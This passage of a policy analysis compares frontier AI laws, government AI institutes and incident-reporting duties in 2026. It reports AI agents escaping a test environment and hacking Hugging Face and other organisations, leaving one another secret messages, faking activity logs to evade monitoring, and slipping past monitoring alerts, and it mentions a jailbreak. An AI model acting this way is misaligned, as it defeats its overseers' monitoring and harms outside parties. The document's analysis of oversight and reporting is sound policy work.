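The trade associations continued to oppose the bill after it passed. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association told Governor JB Pritzker that there were no recognised certification standards, licences or oversight for AI auditors. It asked Illinois to study the matter first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do.

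NetChoice, another trade association, objected more forcefully. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified on its behalf that companies cannot follow "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier model safety because nobody has written any. Bos said companies would have to hire auditors who do not exist or risk penalties of up to $3 million. A week later, Bos asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit clause. The governor signed the bill unchanged on 6 July.

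Some of these arguments do not apply to the bill. In her testimony, Bos criticised a ban on deploying models with "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, but the text before the House contained neither. She left both complaints out of her later letter. She also warned about the burden on start-ups, although the audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

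CCIA's preferred alternative involves a harder task than the one Illinois set. CCIA says Virginia is studying organisations that would assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage, which is close to outside evaluation, and whether objective measures for this exist. Illinois's task is to check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, which doesn't require agreement on how to measure a model's danger.

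The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes a similar reply, calling the audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The centre adds that auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that a guaranteed market will encourage them to develop methods and standards. The point about the market is plausible, since few firms would invest in auditing if no developer had to buy it.

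The objection still has some force because Illinois has no exception like the one in the EU's Code for a company that looks for a qualified outsider and finds none. A developer in that position would have to hope that the Attorney General chose not to sue, or that a court set a low penalty, since the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. A similar exception that required proof of a serious search would have answered most of the objection while keeping the audit requirement.

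Vague frameworks are a bigger problem than missing auditors. No auditor could find that a company had broken a promise like "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU centre quotes. Bengio's remark about homework only partly applies in Illinois, where an outsider will audit the company but the company still writes the framework it is audited against. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study that defends California's approach, also concedes that the state needs to strengthen what Ziosi and colleagues call its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

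### Access that companies grant voluntarily

Anthropic and OpenAI are already giving outsiders more access, without waiting for 2028. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and the start-up Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

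This access could reveal more than an Illinois audit, because people who work alongside a company's staff may notice problems that are missing from the documents an auditor reads. They could also do some of the outside testing that the Code expects. If they help assess a new model's catastrophic risks, SB 53 requires the company to disclose how much they were involved.

Giving outside evaluators access does not replace the Illinois audit, because the evaluators need not check whether the company followed its framework, certify the result or send a report to the state. METR or another evaluator might become an Illinois auditor if it met the independence rules, but the company would still have to commission a separate report with the contents the law prescribes. The access also depends on each company's consent, and none of the three state laws would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from ending it.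 A large developer that skips its Illinois audit, however, can be fined.

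## The mandates of government AI institutes

Most government testers also need a developer's consent to test its models. At Bletchley, governments promised to build public bodies that could test frontier models and to ensure that outside testing took place. They built the bodies, but of the five compared below, only the EU's has a legal right to obtain a model. In January 2025, President Trump repealed a US requirement to report safety tests to the government. In June 2026, he set up a voluntary review of new models.

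### From Bletchley to a network of institutes

According to the UK Government, governments at the Bletchley testing session planned to invest in their own capacity to test models and to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed. They accepted a role in outside testing only for models "developed within their countries", and only under "locally applicable legal frameworks". So no government committed to passing a law. The limit to domestic models matters a good deal for Britain, because its institute mostly has to test models from American companies.

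Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. The institute's first goal was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models. The US set up its institute the same month, Japan in February 2024 and South Korea in November 2024. Canada and France have since opened institutes, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

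At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link their AI institutes in an international network. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In December they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The network has no power to obtain models, so its members can share only what companies or national laws let them see.

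### Legal bases and powers

| | Legal basis | Right to obtain a model | Whether results bind anyone | Change of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK AISI** | Part of the science and technology department; no statute of its own | None | No | "Safety" became "Security", February 2025 |
| **US CAISI** | Part of the Commerce Department; no statute of its own | None | No | AI Safety Institute until June 2025; renamed again in October 2026 |
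| **EU AI Office** | Part of the European Commission; powers from the AI Act | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission acts on them | None |
| **South Korean institute** | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026; part of a state research institute | None | No | None |
| **Japanese institute** | Government decision; part of a public IT agency | None | No | None |

Governments kept their promise to build institutes, but outside the EU they can keep their promise to see that models are tested only where companies agree. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, authorises the science minister to run an institute but doesn't entitle the institute to access any company's model. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has called for a statutory right of access.

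Neither the British nor the American institute had the power to obtain models, so their renaming in 2025 did not remove it. Observers took the British change as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or free speech. When the American institute was renamed, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that innovators would "no longer be limited" by standards imposed in the name of national security.

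Yet the work on testing continued. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission". The Commerce Department's list of CAISI's functions, which the innovation policy group SSTI reproduced at the time, still included voluntary agreements with developers. The department also gave CAISI the new task of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by foreign governments. This task fits poorly with the Bletchley plan to promote consistent approaches among governments.

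The American institute, CAISI, was renamed a second time after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law permits. It is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order kept the existing legal definition for now, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* notes. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate still consists of voluntary agreements, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

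A lack of money limits the institute at least as much as its name does. Its operating budget was $15 million in July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the institute needs $84 million a year to do its work under the president's AI action plan.

### Access by agreement

Pre-deployment access means that a company lets a government body test a model before customers can use it. The American institute signed its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. They provided for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The agreements covered only two of the frontier developers and did not provide for publishing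 anything about the tests.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's testing under such agreements focuses on national security, especially cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

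If the testers find something alarming and the company disagrees, neither CAISI nor the British institute can delay the release. They can try to persuade the company, or warn other parts of their governments that have powers of their own.

In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that many companies had not yet given the institutes voluntary pre-release access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. This explanation suited the companies, but it had some basis, since both institutes were only months old and had just agreed to run their first joint test.

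### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary route with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
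2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality and security protect the company's secrets.
3. The developer and the government together select the partners that will have early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that plans to release a model to its partners on 1 March 2027 could give the government access on 30 January or on 26 February. TechTarget reported that a draft allowed 90 days. The order counts back from the release to partners, which may be weeks before the public release, although *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the window as coming before public release.

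The order sets no passing threshold and no procedure for handling disagreements. It also provides that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The order does not guarantee CAISI a role in this process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design, and they need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the assessments may build on CAISI's existing work. But the benchmark is classified, and CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology.

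In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. They come from intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the military and the federal personnel office.

The White House finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Secrecy is defensible for the benchmarks, because a developer that knew a threshold could train a model to stay just below it, but it is harder to defend for the procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework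 was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

At the end of that month, six AI companies signed a separate accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

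### Two disagreements in the summer of 2026

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Axios, Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Semafor reported that the government was blocking foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems, but the entire public lost access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality.

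The government had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. The department lifted the controls on 1 July. According to Noqta, a technology site summarising other press reports, the condition was that Anthropic's filters block more than 99% of jailbreaks that break its policies. Forlini reports only that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before lifting the controls.

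On 26 June, while the controls were still in place, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the administration's request, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), published by Broadband Breakfast. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, although Axios had reported that the administration gave the company a green light.

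*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the process is voluntary in name only. There is good evidence of pressure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. OpenAI dropped that plan two weeks after a competitor had lost its market. Altman later praised the process as very productive, but he needs the same officials' goodwill for his next model and would probably have said so anyway.

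"Licensing" is a less certain description. Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release in July, and Forlini reports no dispute over it. A licensing system would also normally have criteria that applicants could read beforehand, but OpenAI and Anthropic faced a less predictable process.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the legal right to ask a provider of a general-purpose model for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, and ask for source code.

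If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses access or ignores either requirement.

The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission requires anything. If the provider offers to take safety measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This is the most direct way any of these laws turns a company's voluntary promise into an enforceable duty.

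Before a model is released, the European power is narrower than the American arrangement. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it gives the AI Office no general right to test a model at that stage. The office learns about new models in advance mainly from documents that signatories of the Code of Practice send it. Governments at Bletchley wanted tests both before and after deployment. The EU has made testing after deployment enforceable, while the United States has pursued testing before deployment without a statute.

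### The case for and against voluntary access

Companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them. A developer that expects help rather than a fine may hand over early versions of a model and let its engineers explain how the safeguards work, instead of routing every question through its lawyers. The Congressional Research Service sees closer collaboration on security as a benefit for companies that take part. Agreements are also quick to write and change, which is useful because testing methods can be out of date within months.

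The best evidence for this view is that the number of developers with CAISI agreements rose from two to five in May 2026, before the export controls. But the companies may have expected something stricter, since the administration was drafting the executive order that spring. The cooperation of late June and July is weak evidence about voluntary access, because by then OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

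The argument against relying on consent is that a company is least likely to give it when it matters most, which is when the company is racing a competitor or suspects that its model will do badly. Relying on consent also leaves out developers with no reason to cooperate. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 with weights that anyone could download, and CAISI assessed it after the release, according to NIST. CAISI didn't need permission to test the model, but by then nobody could have recalled the downloaded copies, whatever the institute found. A statute would not fully solve this problem, because a foreign developer can stay out of the country that passed it.

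A legal right to access a model is of little use to an institute that lacks the staff to test it. The EU's powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet on whether they make companies more guarded.

Still, the events of June weaken the main argument for leaving access voluntary, which is that it spares companies from coercion. When the administration disagreed with Anthropic, it used a law written for another purpose, and there was no shared standard for judging the problem at issue. Anthropic might well have preferred a statute with published criteria, a fixed testing period and a right to go to court. Several senators made a similar argument that August in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), telling the administration that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". Such a statute could keep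 the existing agreements as the normal route and compel only developers that refuse access or hand over a model too late to test.

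## Reporting incidents to governments

A government can require developers to report when something goes wrong with a model even if it has no right to test that model, and the EU, California, New York and Illinois have all done so. Companies made no promise to report incidents to governments at the Seoul summit, and governments mentioned incidents there only once. The duty came into AI law mainly from older rules on product safety and cybersecurity. EU and California lawmakers limited it largely to incidents that have already caused harm. California officials later concluded that a large cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents did not have to be reported.

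### One phrase at Seoul

The eight numbered commitments that companies made at Seoul do not require them to tell a government about an incident. Under the seventh, companies share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments, but only about how they are carrying out the commitments. Their promise to "work toward information sharing" does not mention incidents either.

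The governments' own texts contain little more. In the three that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, the word "incidents" occurs once, in the Statement of Intent, where leaders listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps they "may" take together. Governments and their AI institutes would have done the monitoring, and they could have relied on news reports.

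In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders did support putting into operation a text that goes further, the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The fourth of the code's eleven actions is to work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", including with governments. So a non-binding promise on incident reporting existed by October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. But the G7 did not set a deadline, define an incident or name an authority to receive the reports. The code may have helped spread the idea, but lawmakers must have found those details elsewhere.

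### Where the duty came from

The EU's incident-reporting rules for AI come from product-safety law, and their deadlines probably come from the rules for medical devices. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, a manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if a patient dies or unexpectedly deteriorates, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. The European Commission included a 15-day reporting duty for high-risk AI systems in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Bletchley. The final Act added limits of ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice then applied the same three time limits to general-purpose models and added a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

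American legislators probably borrowed the 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents from cybersecurity law. A 2022 federal law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident, counted from when they reasonably believe it has happened. California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act used the same deadline and a similar test of reasonable belief. The EU's data protection law also gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, so the deadline was already common, and it is uncertain exactly how it reached the AI bills.

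The origin of California's 15-day deadline is less clear. The number matches the European limit for ordinary cases, but the legislature's findings do not mention Europe. They credit the governor's working group, whose report recommended adverse event reporting, a practice best known from medicine. They do not describe incident reporting as something companies had already promised. A press release from State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", but the commitments it names are safety testing and safety protocols.

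The AI Act's final definition of a reportable incident covers only incidents that lead to harm, although the European Commission's 2021 draft also included those that might have done so. Some older rules for other products are broader. Makers of medical devices in the EU must also report incidents that might have led to a death, and American manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

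California's legislators also narrowed their definition, amending SB 53 to limit some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

### Four reporting duties compared

| | EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
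|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Critical safety incident, of four kinds | Essentially as California | Essentially as California |
| **Who reports** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue | As California | As California |
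| **To whom** | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency |
| **Usual deadline** | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from discovery or reasonable belief | 72 hours |

The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines the four kinds of critical safety incident. In plain words, they are:

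1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

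Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed. This fits poorly with the legislature's findings, which describe reporting as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A model's capabilities emerge some time before it injures someone, so a report made after an injury comes later than the findings describe.

The deadlines in the EU's Code depend on the kind of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

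If a developer discovers on 1 June 2027 that its model has caused a death in a way that all four laws cover, it must report to New York and Illinois by 4 June, to the AI Office by 11 June and to California by 16 June. In practice, a developer that operates in all four places would work to the shortest deadline.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 gives the developer a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York also has a 24-hour rule.

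Small developers must also report incidents, but the main American penalty clauses do not apply to them, so a start-up has little to fear if it does not report.

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can use the same channel, so a company hacked by an AI agent could file its own report. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but may choose whether to review those from the public.

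The public will learn little from these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law, though the office and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Very few companies train models this large, so the office may struggle to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing whose model it was.

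None of these laws creates an independent body to investigate AI incidents the way safety boards investigate plane crashes. California's Attorney General can sue, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation of incidents. Developers also don't have to routinely share what they learn with one another.

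### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). They broke into servers and copied private code, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

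Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

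This is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident. There is no sign that the agents stole a frontier model's weights, let alone that anyone was injured as a result. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but this caused no death or bodily injury. No one has reported harm near the scale that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe.

It is much harder to decide whether the incident counts as deception under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring. SB 53 excludes incidents during an evaluation only if they involve deception and the evaluation was designed to elicit it, whereas OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. Mission Local describes the exclusion too broadly, as applying to any incident during an evaluation.

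The case then depends on whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, if they could foreseeably cause harm on the required scale. Hundreds of agents escaping, coordinating and taking over another company's servers is at least some evidence of increased risk. Officials could reasonably conclude that this evidence was not enough, but the text does not require that conclusion, and a cautious developer might well have filed a report.

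New York and Illinois would face the same question from January 2027, because their definitions are essentially the same. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met that bar. New York's office could issue rules explaining what counts as a materially increased risk, though it presumably could not drop the requirement.

Two earlier bills, SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, would have covered the attack more easily. Under both, an incident could be reportable before anyone suffered harm if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Examples included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. The attack by OpenAI's agents involved both, although the state would still have had to show the increased risk. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local during a run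 for Congress that he believes the bill would have covered the attack. The bill's wording supports that view, although he had an interest in expressing it.

A duty to report earlier might also have changed the outcome. If the law had covered escapes from a test environment, and the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery, a report would have been due on 30 June under a 72-hour deadline or on 12 July under California's 15-day deadline. Under the shorter deadline, officials would have received the warning before the attack began in July, but they would still have needed the power to stop the test or a way to persuade those running it to stop.

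In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but it is disputed whether it had to. According to Fischer and Presta, the attack arguably fell outside the Act's definition because it caused none of the four listed harms. But Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* on the legal site Lawfare, treat the breach as reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be.

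The attack could fall within the definition in several ways. If the five datasets contained personal data about people in the EU, accessing them could have infringed the right to data protection, which is a fundamental right there. A lawyer could also argue that breaking into servers seriously harms property. The Commission has stated in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. For signatories of the Code, which include OpenAI, its five-day deadline also supports treating the attack as a serious incident.

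A bigger obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, because the model behind most of the attack had not been released. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) identifies four readings of the Act that would extend it to models a company uses only internally, and tests them against several objections, especially the exception for scientific research. No court has yet settled whether the Act covers such models. California's law is clearer because it applies to a frontier model whether or not the developer has released it, and the reporting form must include a question about internal use.

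OpenAI's notification is therefore weak evidence that the law required one. The company may simply have been careful about an attack that was already public or soon would be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, which took place in May and involved RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers revealed that incident in September and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. OpenAI had also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as a message board. Euractiv presents the missing RubyGems report as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledges that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

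Companies have also been slow to tell the people affected. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

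### California's lawsuit and the EU's requests

California sued OpenAI even though state officials had decided that SB 53 did not require a report. Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and filed the suit in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

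The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance claim concerns the danger to other people and organisations with internet-connected computers, who the state says should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. Neither claim depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident.

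The investigation also produced information that the reporting law had not. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint counts 27 publicly disclosed incidents. These are allegations, and some of the 80 may have been minor. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all of them and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI telling CNBC that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

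The penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted misled customers instead, the total could be far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders Bonta is seeking on how OpenAI tests its models probably matter more than the penalties.

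The Commission has moved more slowly. It gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and into Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

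Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said such requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not list late or missing incident reports.

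*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That case would rest on the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far into research, so the exemption that makes the reporting duty uncertain could also defeat this case.

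### GovAI's proposed repairs

GovAI argues that the public learned about the recent incidents from companies' own announcements, independent researchers, hacked firms and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting duties. Its brief recommends seven changes:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
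4. Make it easier to tell whose agent carried out an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry.

The proposal on near misses would fix the main gap in California's rules, and the one on training and internal use would fix the main gap in the EU's. Preserving data matters because agents that fake their own logs can destroy the evidence of what they did. Independent investigation would also be a real change. The investigators OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face attack could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. The sightings in late May fell outside that period.

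If one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small state office. Developers would also have to decide quickly which events count, and OpenAI's staff judged the alert of 27 June too minor to stop a test. A narrower rule could require a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission. It would have covered the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk. But it would not have covered the early escapes, which offered the best chance to prevent the attack.

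Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own admission of more than 80 incidents against it, which may make other developers less willing to disclose theirs. A safe harbour for companies that report early might produce more candid accounts, but it could also weaken the kind of lawsuit that made that number public. Limiting the safe harbour to penalties for late or incomplete reports would avoid much of that problem, since the state could still sue over deceptive promises or dangerous tests.

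Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but since the attack have called for strengthening SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the law's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and changing that definition would take a new bill.

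## Countries that signed and what they enacted

Outside the EU and the three American states, most governments that signed the summit declarations have passed no law on severe risks from frontier AI. The eight countries below all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and all except China also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Their approaches since then have differed widely, although their commitments were similar.

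| | Main instrument for advanced models | Binding safety duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Voluntary testing agreements with its AI institute | None |
| **South Korea** | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, and report to the science minister |
| **France** | EU AI Act | As in the rest of the EU |
| **India** | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | None |
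| **United States (federal)** | Voluntary testing agreements, Executive Order 14409 and a joint pledge by six companies | None |
| **Japan** | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | A general duty to cooperate with government policy, without penalties |
| **Canada** | Voluntary code of conduct, September 2023 | None |
| **China** | Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Security assessments for some public services, mainly concerned with content |

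### South Korea, France and India

South Korea is the only summit host with a frontier AI law of its own. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computing power than a threshold the government sets by decree. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of these systems throughout their life, set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister.

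The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American statutes, but it also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and that its risks seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. Officials said in January 2026 that no model yet met all three conditions.

The penalties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The minister can fine a company for neglecting its duties under Article 32 only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The science ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the first could not come before late January 2027. Until then, it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

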